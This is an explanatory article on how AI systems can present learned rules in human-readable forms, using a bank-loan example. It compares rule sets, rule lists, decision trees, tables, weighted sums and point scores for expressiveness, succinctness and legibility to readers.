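# Human-readable representations of rules learned by AI systems: expressiveness versus legibility

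## What a learned rule is, and what makes it expressive or legible

Some AI systems express what they have learned from data in forms that people can read: if-then statements, point scores, logical formulas, short programs or tables of probabilities. In any of these forms, a learned rule is a statement, induced from data, of what holds or what to predict under given conditions. A more expressive form can capture more of what the system found in the data, but the result may be harder to read.

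Suppose a bank has records of past loans and wants a rule for new applicants. One system returns "if income is below 20,000 and the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse". Another system returns a rule with 40 conditions from the same records. On new applicants, the short rule is right 80% of the time and the long one 82%. A loan officer can apply the short rule from memory. If an applicant objects that the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the officer can see that the rule would not refuse the loan without it. If wages rise and 20,000 is no longer a sensible limit, the officer knows which number to change. The long rule needs a form or a computer, and when it refuses someone who looks like a safe borrower, the officer has 40 conditions to check for the fault.

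Long rules also leave more room for clerical mistakes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. If clerks get 1% of its 130 or more entries wrong, more than half of all forms contain at least one error. For the invented loan rules, with one entry per condition, the share is about 33% for the long rule (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and 2% for the short one. Not every wrong entry changes a decision, so suppose the officer misapplies the long rule once in ten cases and the short rule once in a hundred, whether or not the rule itself is right. Although the long rule is the better predictor when applied correctly, it then gives the right decision in 75.6% of cases (0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18), compared with 79.4% for the short rule.

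A condition is one test inside a rule, such as "income is below 20,000". The rule language is the set of all rules a system can produce. The designer fixes it before learning begins, so if it has no condition for missed payments, the system cannot learn a rule about them, however much data it has. Many rule languages combine several if-then rules, either in a rule set, which has no order, or in a rule list, which is read from the top until a rule applies and decides the outcome. The reader is the person a rule is for, with a stated level of training. Here, the reader is a loan officer who knows the bank's products but no statistics.

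### Expressiveness, succinctness, complexity and accuracy

The expressiveness of a rule language is the range of patterns it can state. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls model A more expressive than model B if A can approximate at least every function that B can. If every condition in the bank's language compares one figure with a fixed number, no finite rule can state "debt is more than half of income" exactly. The system can only approximate it with a series of combined conditions, such as "income below 20,000 and debt above 10,000, or income below 30,000 and debt above 15,000", and so on. A language whose conditions can also compare two figures with each other can state the rule in one condition.

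Succinctness is how briefly a rule language can state a given pattern, and two languages that can state exactly the same patterns may still differ enormously in it. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who shows at least half of the warning signs on a list. A rule set that can only join signs with "and" needs a separate rule for every way of picking half the list, which means 6 rules for four signs, 252 for ten, and 184,756 for twenty. A language with the phrase "at least ten of these twenty" needs one line for the twenty-sign list. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) points out that one formula being 100 characters shorter proves little about a language. Showing that a language is exponentially more succinct requires a sequence of formulas along which the gap keeps growing.

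*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) defines succinctness formally for propositional logic, the logic of yes/no facts joined by "and", "or" and "not". Language L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every sentence α in L₂ has an equivalent sentence β in L₁ with |β| ≤ p(|α|), where the bars denote size. Darwiche and Marquis compare only languages in which every propositional sentence has an equivalent, so all are equally expressive and only length varies. They also distinguish languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages built for machines to answer questions quickly, and remark that the most powerful of the machine languages are unsuitable for people to interpret; a very compact notation can therefore be illegible.

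Unlike both, complexity is a property of a particular rule. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues measure it in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) by counting a rule's predicate symbols (names of properties and relations), function symbols and variables. An expressive language still contains many simple rules, since any language that allows rules with 40 conditions also allows rules with two. Knowing the language is therefore not enough to predict how complex a learned rule will be.

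Accuracy is how often a rule's output matches what actually happens. A rule can be simple and easy to apply but still worthless. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives the example of a rule that temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Researchers dispute whether simpler rules must be less accurate, and Rudin argues that they need not be for most data with meaningful features.

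### Why a richer language can give a shorter rule

Gambhir and colleagues hold that expressiveness and interpretability trade off. They put neural networks, which can fit almost anything but are nearly impossible to follow, at one end, and formulas with a few parameters, such as Newton's law of gravity, at the other. This is a fair comparison between whole families of models, but it does not carry over to a single pattern, because a language with the right extra feature may state that pattern in a line where a language without it needs pages.

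*Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example. Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning that produces logic programs, which are sets of logical rules. The task is to learn to find the last letter of a word from examples such as "logic" and "c". Without recursion, which lets a rule refer to itself, the system has to learn a separate clause for each word length. With recursion, it needs only two clauses. If nothing follows the first letter, the answer is that letter. Otherwise, the answer is the last letter of what remains after removing the first. By the symbol count of Muggleton and colleagues, the recursive program has a complexity of 20. The non-recursive program has a complexity of 42 if it handles words of up to three letters and 245 if it handles words of up to ten, and it still fails on longer words.

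An invented concept is an intermediate notion that the learning system defines for itself and then uses in its rules. For example, the loan system could define "stretched" as having debt above half of income and no savings, then use that word instead of repeating both conditions.

A shorter rule is not always easier to read, though. To follow a recursive rule, the reader has to repeat a step and keep track of the repetitions, and the rule's length does not reflect that work. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) therefore uses a second measure, cognitive cost, which approximates the effort of running a program in one's head. Counting symbols is easy and useful, but only readers can determine whether a rule is legible.

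### Michie's criteria and a measure of legibility

The idea of judging a learning system by its effect on readers goes back to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who set out three criteria in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also gives its hypotheses in symbolic form. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than people who have studied only the training data. Both loan rules meet the strong criterion. Whether either meets the ultra-strong criterion is an empirical question, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it.

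Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the decades after Michie, and blamed the lack of a workable definition of comprehension. They took theirs from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions, some of which call for inference. For a population S and a rule P, comprehensibility is

C(S, P) = the average, over people s in S, of a(s, P),

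where a(s, P) is the proportion of new cases that person s classifies correctly by the rule "after brief study and without further sight" of it. The cases come at random from the domain that the rule covers. Legibility, as a term for the same quantity, is how accurately stated readers can use a rule on new cases after studying it. A test of this sort, in which a reader predicts the output of a model or rule for a given case, is a forward simulation.

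Under this definition, a reader who applies the odd-and-even weather rule perfectly scores 100%, because answers are scored against the rule, not the weather. Hiding the rule also makes the test partly one of memory, which puts the 40-condition rule at a greater disadvantage than it would have in a real office, where the officer can keep the page on the desk. Muggleton and colleagues relaxed this condition in their own first experiment by showing the program again beside the first question.

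*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tests the ultra-strong criterion by comparing two random groups from the same population. One group studies the examples and the other studies the machine's explanation. To meet the criterion, the second group's mean score must be higher than the first's by a statistically significant amount. An explanation can also lower scores. In simple two-player games, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that people who received a learned theory too demanding for them played significantly worse than people who had learned unaided. A judge's opinion of an explanation cannot replace the test. In the 2025 trial, on finding faults in electrical circuits, language models rated automatically written explanations above older hand-made templates, but learners gained nothing from the automatic explanations over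 studying alone.

The measure leaves out much of what the loan officer needs. Applying a rule is different from being able to state it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's classifications from highlighted stretches of a graph. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. To dispute a refusal, the officer must also be able to say what change to a case would alter the output, and counterfactual simulation tests this ability.

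Correcting a rule takes another skill. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 students to write and revise rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones supplied by a system, and they often did not know where to set a numerical threshold. Good scores on forward simulation would not have revealed either of these findings. Fürnkranz and colleagues also call a rule more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the reader's prior knowledge, and more plausible if the reader is more likely to accept it as an explanation. They treat comprehension as a precondition of both, which is a good reason to measure it first, because an officer who cannot work out what a rule does with an applicant cannot make an informed objection to it.

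### Rules that are the model and rules that describe one

The bank might use its two-condition rule to make decisions, or it might decide with a neural network and show the officer a two-condition rule that usually agrees with the network. In the first case the rule is the model, so an officer who understands the rule understands how the decision was made. In the second the rule is an approximation, which researchers call a surrogate. Gambhir and colleagues call the first kind of interpretability intrinsic and the second post-hoc.

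*Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) shows how the second kind is produced. The method feeds company data to a finished model, which it leaves unchanged, and learns rules from the model's predictions instead of from whether the companies actually defaulted. These rules should then be checked for fidelity, which is how often a simple rule gives the same output as the complex model it describes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this comparison between a surrogate and the original model as a common strategy. The choice of score matters when one outcome is rare. If a model predicts default for 3 companies in 100, the rule "no company defaults" agrees with it 97% of the time. The corporate default study uses balanced accuracy, which averages the agreement rates for the two classes and gives that rule 50%.

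In *ReasonX* (2026), a decision tree three levels deep agrees with a much larger model on 92.1% of cases held back from training. A deeper tree would agree more often, but its rules would be more complex. The tree's accuracy on these cases can therefore differ from the large model's by at most 7.9 percentage points, but a complex model's advantage over a simple one is often smaller than that. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but lost the predictive gains that distinguished it. Some did worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

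Rudin goes further, arguing that a surrogate that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, so any surrogate worth having must be wrong about the model somewhere, and the reader does not know where. Even where its predictions match the model's, a surrogate can use different features. For example, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in US data, may agree closely with a rule that mentions race, although the model never uses race. A judge who read that rule would understand it but be misled about the model, and the rule's clarity would make it easier to believe. For decisions about individual people, Rudin seems right to conclude that a rule should make the decision where it performs about as well as the complex model. Surrogates remain useful as summaries of a model's behaviour, provided that their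 fidelity is reported with them.

### Legible to whom

A claim of legibility has no definite meaning unless it specifies the population of readers, the S in C(S, P). Muggleton and colleagues call a name public for a population if every member already knows what it stands for, and private otherwise. "Avoid parallel fifths" is a complete instruction to someone who has studied harmony. The same rule is less legible to a reader who first has to learn that a fifth is a certain distance between two notes, and that fifths are parallel when two voices a fifth apart move in the same direction and end up a fifth apart again. The participants in Muggleton and colleagues' experiments were students who had all studied logic and the programming language Prolog, so the students' scores can't be used to predict how well loan officers would do with the same programs.

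A reader's purpose matters as well as their training. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of an infection. A doctor may want it explained by the patient's medical condition, while the patient may want it explained by habits they can change. Both explanations may be true, but each person would find the other's unsatisfying.

### The order of the designer's decisions

A designer should therefore begin by asking who will read the rule and whether they will apply it, dispute it, correct it or learn from it. For languages that machines use, Darwiche and Marquis likewise recommend first listing the operations the application needs, then choosing the most succinct language that supports them. Gambhir and colleagues recommend that scientists decide in advance what they will do with an interpretation, partly to guard against confirmation bias.

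Next, the designer decides whether the rules will be the model itself or a description of another model, and then chooses their form, which determines what the rules can express. Gambhir and colleagues advise scientists to use the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, which is a sensible default here. Before learning begins, the designer also chooses which concepts may appear in conditions, and then sets a limit on size. The limit comes after the concepts because the same pattern may need two conditions in one vocabulary and 40 in another. Once the system has produced its rules, the designer puts them into words or diagrams, tests them on the readers chosen at the start, and compares them with what people in the field already know. If the test or the comparison gives poor results, the designer often has to return to the concepts or the form, because rewording cannot add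 a distinction that the rule language lacks.

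## Choosing between rule sets, rule lists, trees and tables

A designer who wants if-then rules can choose from four common forms: rule sets, rule lists, decision trees and decision tables. Suppose the bank's records hold three yes/no facts about each past borrower, giving eight possible kinds of borrower (2³). Suppose also that all borrowers of the same kind had the same outcome.

| Guarantor | Income below 20,000 | Missed payment | Outcome |
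|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | repaid |
| yes | yes | no | repaid |
| yes | no | yes | repaid |
| yes | no | no | repaid |
| no | yes | yes | defaulted |
| no | yes | no | defaulted |
| no | no | yes | defaulted |
| no | no | no | repaid |

The bank wants to refuse the three kinds that defaulted.

### One policy in four forms

As a rule set, the policy has two rules and a default:

- If there is no guarantor and income is below 20,000, refuse.
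- If there is no guarantor and the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
- If neither rule applies, approve.

The officer can check the two rules in either order, and each is true on its own. As a rule list, the same policy needs only one condition per rule, but the order matters, because the first rule that applies decides:

1. If there is a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if income is below 20,000, refuse.
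3. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the decision list and described it as a general pattern with exceptions, in which the exceptions come before the general patterns.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions:

- Is there a guarantor?
  - Yes: approve.
  - No: is income below 20,000?
    - Yes: refuse.
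    - No: did the applicant miss a payment?
      - Yes: refuse.
      - No: approve.

The officer follows one path from the first question to a decision. The end points are called leaves, and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path. This tree has four leaves and a depth of three. It has the same questions as the list, in the same order, but a tree can have different questions on different branches, whereas in a list a "yes" always ends the search.

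A decision table has a row for each fact and for the decision, and a column for each rule:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | yes | no | no | no |
| Income below 20,000 | – | yes | no | no |
| Missed payment | – | – | yes | no |
| Decision | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |

The officer looks for the column that matches the applicant. A dash means the answer makes no difference. The table started with eight columns, one for each kind of borrower. The four columns for borrowers with a guarantor were merged into column A, and the two for borrowers with no guarantor and a low income into column B. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2018) describe such merging as a common way to simplify a table.

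### What the forms can state, and at what length

If their size is unlimited, all four forms can state any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no features. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible cases. A rule set can have one rule, naming all n features, for each case that should get a "yes", and a default of "no". A list can contain the same rules in any order, a tree can test all n features on every path, and a table can have a column for every case. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, treats lists, trees and tables as essentially equal in expressiveness, differing mostly in syntax. In practice, the forms differ in succinctness.

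Rivest compared the forms under a limit of k conditions per rule, for any k smaller than the number of features. A rule set whose rules all give the same decision, with a default for everyone else, becomes a list under the same limit if the designer writes the rules in any order and puts the default last. A tree of depth k also becomes such a list, because each path that ends in "refuse" becomes a rule with at most k conditions. The reverse conversions are not always possible. Rivest shows this for rule sets with a list of the same shape as the loan list, which has one condition per rule. No rule set can state the loan policy under that limit, because no single fact is enough for a refusal, and a low-risk applicant without a guarantor needs two facts for an approval.

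Rivest's proof for larger k contained a faulty step, which Kohavi and Benson (1993) repaired in *Research Note on Decision Lists* by proving a stronger result. An odd lending policy can illustrate it. A bank records whether an applicant has a guarantor and whether each of nine warning signs is present. It approves applicants with a guarantor and refuses the rest, but reverses the decision for applicants with all nine signs. An applicant with all nine signs and no guarantor therefore gets a loan, and changing any one of those ten facts would lead to a refusal. A rule set needs a rule with ten conditions to approve this applicant, because a rule that left out any of the facts would also approve someone who should be refused. A rule list needs at most two conditions per rule. For each sign, it has the rules "if the sign is absent and there is a guarantor, approve" and "if the sign is absent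 and there is no guarantor, refuse". It then ends with "if there is a guarantor, refuse; otherwise, approve".

That list has 20 lines, though, while the rule set has 11: nine rules with two conditions each, the rule with ten, and the default. Rivest's theorem limits the length of the longest rule but not the number of rules. It shows that a list can keep every line short where a set or a tree can't, but not that the whole list will be shorter or easier to read.

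Restricting a rule language to make it easier to read can make its rules harder for a computer to learn. Rivest, who was mainly interested in learning, gives an efficient method for learning rule lists with at most k conditions per rule. These lists can express everything that sets of at most k rules can. Yet for any k of two or more, no efficient method can reliably learn such sets from examples unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions.

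Trees are the most restricted of these forms for a given depth. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) points out that a tree of depth L can be turned into a rule set of at most 2^(L−1) rules with L conditions each, but many rule sets of that size do not fit into a tree of depth L. Suppose the bank refuses applicants who have a low income and high debt, and also those who are new customers and have missed a payment. A rule set needs two rules with two conditions each. A tree of depth two has at most three questions, so it cannot test all four conditions. A tree that expresses both rules needs seven leaves, because the questions about new customers and missed payments must appear twice, once for applicants with a sufficient income and again for those with a low income but little debt.

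### Counting

All four forms are bad at expressing conditions that depend on a count. The bank from the earlier example refuses anyone with at least half of the warning signs on a list, here two of the four signs A, B, C and D. A rule set needs at least six rules (4 × 3 / 2) to express this policy, one for each pair of signs. The rule that refuses an applicant with exactly two signs must require both, since otherwise it would also refuse someone with only one of them. Because it requires both, it misses an applicant who has exactly some other pair.

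A tree tests the signs one at a time and stops at the second "yes" or the third "no". The second "yes" can come at the second test in one way, at the third in two ways and at the fourth in three ways, so the tree has six leaves for refusal. The third "no" can come at the third test in one way and at the fourth in three ways, which adds four leaves for approval. The tree has ten leaves in total.

The same reasoning works for "at least m of n". Let L(n, m) be the number of leaves. After a "yes" to the first question, the tree still has to find m − 1 signs among n − 1, and after a "no" it has to find m among n − 1. Therefore

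L(n, m) = L(n − 1, m − 1) + L(n − 1, m),

with one leaf wherever the answer is already settled. This is the recurrence behind Pascal's triangle, and its solution is L(n, m) = C(n + 1, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two of four it gives C(5, 2) = 10. For "at least five of ten" it gives C(11, 5) = 462 leaves, of which 252 refuse and 210 approve. The rule set for refusals has C(10, 5) = 252 rules with five conditions each. Writing rules for approvals instead ("at least six of the ten signs are absent") takes 210 rules with six conditions each. Both versions contain 1,260 conditions.

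A list can do better in the small case by mixing refusals with approvals:

1. If A and B are both present, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if C and D are both present, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if A and B are both absent, approve.
4. Otherwise, if C and D are both absent, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

This list is correct, and it has four rules and a default, compared with the set's six and a default. But a reader would need some time to work out that the last line covers exactly the applicants who have one sign from each pair, and might never notice that the rules depend on a count of the signs. The statement "refuse if at least two of the four signs are present" is shorter than any of these versions and amounts to a point score with one point per sign. A designer can also add a count of the signs to the vocabulary, and then any of the four forms can express the policy with a single condition.

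### How each form misleads

The last line of that list shows the main danger of lists: each rule has the unwritten condition that no earlier rule applied. In the loan list, "if the applicant missed a payment, refuse" covers only applicants with no guarantor and an income of at least 20,000. An officer who quotes that line alone to a refused applicant misstates the policy, since people with a guarantor get loans despite missed payments. Adding all the unwritten conditions makes the explanation true but too long. Income can be left out because the bank would also have refused the applicant with a lower one, so the correct reason is "no guarantor and a missed payment".

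Logicians call a reason of this kind an abductive explanation. It is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and removing any fact from the set would break that guarantee. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev that finding such an explanation for a rule list is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every list. An officer can find one for a four-line list by trial and error, but finding one for a 50-line list by hand may be impossible. Siala and colleagues left rule lists out of their analysis because of this difficulty.

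Two rules in a rule set can apply to the same case and give different decisions. Suppose the bank adds the rule "if savings are above 10,000, approve". An applicant with those savings, no guarantor and a low income then matches both this rule and a refusal rule. Siala and colleagues call this negative overlap. The software must have a method for resolving the conflict, and a reader who doesn't know that method can't predict the decision. Overlap is harmless when the rules agree, as the two refusal rules do for an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and a missed payment. Such conflicts can't occur in a set whose rules all give the same decision, with a default for everyone else.

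Trees have no overlap, because each case follows exactly one path, but a path can contain conditions that don't affect the outcome. In the path "no guarantor, income not below 20,000, missed payment: refuse", the income condition is unnecessary because the path for lower incomes also ends in refusal. An applicant who reads the path as a list of reasons may conclude that income affected the decision. Deleting the income condition turns the tree's two refusing paths into the two rules of the rule set. Siala and colleagues call this kind of condition globally redundant, because other rules already cover the alternative. A locally redundant condition follows from the rest of its own rule, such as "older than ten" in a rule that requires a salary, if only adults earn one.

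Tables can have overlapping rules too, as well as gaps. Calvanese and colleagues give the usual standard that every possible input should match exactly one rule. The layout makes this fairly easy to check in a small table, but a full table for ten yes/no facts has 1,024 columns before any are merged.

Siala and colleagues measured how often common software produces these defects. In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different outputs overlapped. The figure was 99% for Boomer, which combines the votes of many rules and relies on overlap for its accuracy. These figures overstate the trouble an officer would have in practice, because they count a pair as overlapping if any possible case could trigger both rules, however rare that case is, and two short rules about unrelated features can almost always apply together. Few people would try to read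 the average Orange set anyway, since it had 175 rules.

The results for trees are more worrying, because people do read trees and generally trust them. Siala and colleagues examined 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. They found globally redundant conditions in 175 of them, and the other 21 exceeded the one-hour time limit. In the affected trees, a third of the conditions were globally redundant. Software that searches for the best possible tree, instead of adding one question at a time, did better. Of its 177 trees, 135 had globally redundant conditions, which made up 10% of the conditions in those trees.

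Siala and colleagues propose checking rules for overlap and redundancy with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. To test whether two rules overlap, the designer combines their conditions with known facts about the domain, such as the fact that no unemployed person has a salary above 50,000. If a solution exists, the rules overlap. To test whether a condition is redundant, the designer replaces it with its opposite. If no possible case fits the changed rule, or if other rules with the same output already cover every case that does, the designer can remove the condition. SAT problems are hard in the worst case, but these were manageable. Finding every negative overlap took 76 seconds of computing time for an average Orange set.

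The order of deletion affects which conditions remain, so the designer should first try to remove the ones that readers find hardest to check. Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule set has no negative overlap or redundant conditions, and each condition names one exact value, then the conditions of any rule that applies form an abductive explanation. The officer can then read the reason for a refusal directly from the rule. However, the guarantee depends on complete knowledge of the domain, and the designer may miss some facts.

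The same problem affects rules that describe another model. Anchors are if-then rules, each meant to give sufficient conditions for one prediction of a complex model. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for four models trained on data from an online lender, and between 1% and 9% of the pairs of anchors with different outputs overlapped. A loan officer using two overlapping anchors could therefore see an applicant who fits both, although the model gives only one answer.

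### What readers do with them

Experiments on readers go back at least to *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992), when systems analysts used both forms to agree a program's logic with its users. The best-known comparison is *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011). It gave inexperienced users problem-solving tasks with tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions compare a weighted combination of features with a threshold. Users were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident in their answers with tables. In a vote afterwards, they also clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

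Two studies from 2017 found that readers had trouble with rule lists. One of them, *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017), introduced rule sets whose conditions can name several values, such as "state is California, Texas, Arizona or Oregon". A rule that joins this condition to "married or divorced" replaces eight ordinary rules (4 × 2). Wang sent a quiz to 70 undergraduates on a machine learning course, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each student saw one model from each of five learning methods, all trained to predict credit card default, and used each model to predict two cases. The students were most accurate with the new method and an older kind of rule set, and least accurate with a rule list.

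Wang suggests that the "else-if" order caused the errors. Length does not explain them, because the lists averaged 15 conditions in Wang's accuracy tests on the same data, while two methods whose readers made fewer mistakes averaged 23 and 35. But the evidence that order was the cause is weak, because the models also differed in content, each student answered only two questions per model, and in the introduction Wang classes one of the four supposedly unordered methods as ordered.

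Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, asked harder questions of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students studied a tree with 31 nodes (questions and leaves together) and a much shorter rule list, both describing a complex model that predicted diabetes risk. Some questions required a prediction. Others required students to identify the patients for whom a fact mattered, such as the smokers a hospital should help to quit to reduce diabetes. Over five questions, the students did significantly better with the tree (p = 0.02). On one question about the list, they had to see that only the first three lines were relevant to patients on arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree.

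In a second task, on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues compared a tree of 15 nodes with a rule set and found no significant difference. The difficulty in the first task may therefore come from the order of the rules rather than from if-then rules in general. But the students saw the tree as a diagram and the list as program text, and the two had different contents. Both 2017 papers also introduced a new learning method, and in each paper the form produced by that method performed best or tied for best.

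Depth probably explains why a large tree was easier than a short list. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues collected answers to 98 questions about trees from 69 people and found that the most important influence was how deep into the tree a reader had to go to answer. A balanced tree with 31 nodes has 15 questions and 16 leaves, but each path has only four questions. A reader of a list may have to rule out every line before the one that applies.

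Recent work has not settled the ranking of the logical forms. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four simplified versions of equations for loans and online fraud, most of them numeric. Between 92% and 100% of answers were correct for every version, so the test was too easy to distinguish the versions. Preferences differed by profession, which is a reason not to choose a form by asking developers what they like.

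### Matching the form to the task

For a loan officer who handles one applicant at a time, a table is best when there are only a few facts to check. The evidence for this comes mainly from Huysmans and colleagues. A table also makes gaps visible to anyone who audits the policy. When there are too many facts for a table, a tree is better, provided its paths are short. The total number of leaves matters less, since the officer reads only one path per applicant.

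If the officer must justify refusals or answer objections, a rule set in which every rule leads to refusal works better. Each rule is then a complete reason the officer can quote, provided the designer has removed redundant conditions. A path through a tree can serve the same purpose if its redundant conditions are also removed.

A rule list suits a policy that people think of as a general pattern with a few exceptions, such as "approve anyone with a guarantor, then look at income". The list should be short, and every line after the first should begin with "otherwise". Lists work poorly for readers who will look up a single line in the middle or who need to know which facts mattered in a particular case. If the pattern depends on how many conditions are met, the designer should state it as a count.

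A system can learn rules in one form and show them to readers in another. A designer can use Rivest's method to learn a rule list, convert it to a table or rule set, and remove redundant conditions before anyone reads it. The converted version makes the same decisions but can be much longer, so the designer should check its size before promising it to readers.

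## Choosing a numeric form: weights, points and curves

A count gives every condition the same importance. A bank may find that a missed payment matters twice as much as a recent change of address, or that risk rises steadily with debt and has no natural threshold. Numeric forms can express both, but the reader has to do some arithmetic to use them.

### Weighted sums

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called its weight, and adds up the results. For features x₁ to xₙ the total is

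s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

where w₀ is a constant. The system then compares s with a threshold, or converts it into a probability, usually with the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose the bank's model adds 0.8 for each missed payment and 0.05 for each thousand of debt, subtracts 0.04 for each thousand of income, and refuses anyone whose total is above zero. An applicant with one missed payment, a debt of 20,000 and an income of 30,000 has a total of 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.2 = 0.6, so the bank refuses. The officer can also work out that repaying 12,000 of the debt would change the decision, because it would lower the total by 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, to zero.

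A weighted sum can represent some patterns that if-then rules express badly. "Debt is more than half of income" becomes debt − 0.5 × income > 0, and equal weights on a list of warning signs give a count of the signs present. Weights also let a strength in one feature make up for a weakness in another.

Readers can easily misjudge which features matter, because the size of a weight depends on the feature's unit. The weight for debt (0.05) is much smaller than the weight for a missed payment (0.8), but this applicant's debt adds more to the total. If the designer recorded debt in single units of currency instead of thousands, the weight would shrink to 0.00005 and every decision would stay the same.

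### "A or B but not both"

Some simple patterns are beyond any weighted sum. Suppose the bank wants to flag applications where the form and the tax record disagree about whether the applicant has a job. Let A be 1 if the form lists a job and B be 1 if the tax record does, and 0 otherwise. The bank should flag an application if A or B is 1, but not both. Suppose that weights a and b and a threshold t could do this, with a flag whenever aA + bB ≥ t. Then:

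- with neither, there is no flag, so 0 < t;
- with A alone, there is a flag, so a ≥ t;
- with B alone, there is a flag, so b ≥ t;
- with both, there is no flag, so a + b < t.

Adding the second and third lines gives a + b ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth line, so no such weights exist. A rule set needs only two rules with two conditions each to express the same function.

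The designer can repair the sum by adding an interaction term, which is a weight on the product of two features. The total A + B − 2AB is 1 when exactly one of the two is true and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 1 works. But the officer can no longer tell what A contributes without checking B, because changing A from 0 to 1 adds one if B is 0 and subtracts one if B is 1. Each interaction in the model is another exception to remember, and there are 45 possible pairs with ten features and 190 with twenty. A single yes/no feature called "the form and the tax record disagree" would give the same result with one weight.

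### Points on a card

A point score is a weighted sum in which the features are usually yes/no conditions and the weights are small whole numbers. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke. A panel of experts chose its conditions and points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count one point each, and an earlier stroke or near-stroke counts two. The doctor adds the points and looks up the risk:

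| Points | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with diabetes and an earlier stroke has four points and a risk of 8.5%. Without the diabetes, the same patient would have three points and a risk of 5.9%, and a doctor can work out both risks without a calculator.

The card is convenient but leaves out some detail. A patient gains a point on turning 75 and no more for age over the next twenty years. The first point adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk and the sixth adds 5.7, so a reader who remembers the points but not the table may misjudge how much a condition adds.

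### Why rounding changes decisions

The usual way to produce a card from data is to fit a linear model and round its weights. Rounding can change decisions even in a tiny model. Take two yes/no features with weights 1.4 and 0.6 and a threshold of 1.2. A case with only the first feature scores 1.4 and gets a "yes", while a case with only the second scores 0.6 and gets a "no". Rounding turns both weights into 1. If the threshold stays at 1.2, the case with only the first feature changes to "no". If the threshold is also rounded to 1, that case gets a "yes" again, but the case with only the second feature changes to "yes" too. No threshold can reproduce both original decisions, because the two features now have equal weight.

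Multiplying everything by 1.5 before rounding avoids the problem. The weights become 2.1 and 0.9 and the threshold 1.8, which round to 2, 1 and 2, and all four possible cases keep their original decisions. With more features, finding a good multiplier is harder. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Rounding removes half the features and gives the first the same weight as the next two.

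Ustun and Rudin measured how much rounding worsens models on six public data sets, using AUC and calibration error. They allowed at most five features and points from −5 to 5. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed frequency. For telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, plain rounding left a single feature, with an AUC of 0.890 and a calibration error of 22.1%. A direct search for whole-number points achieved an AUC of 0.989 and a calibration error of 1.8%.

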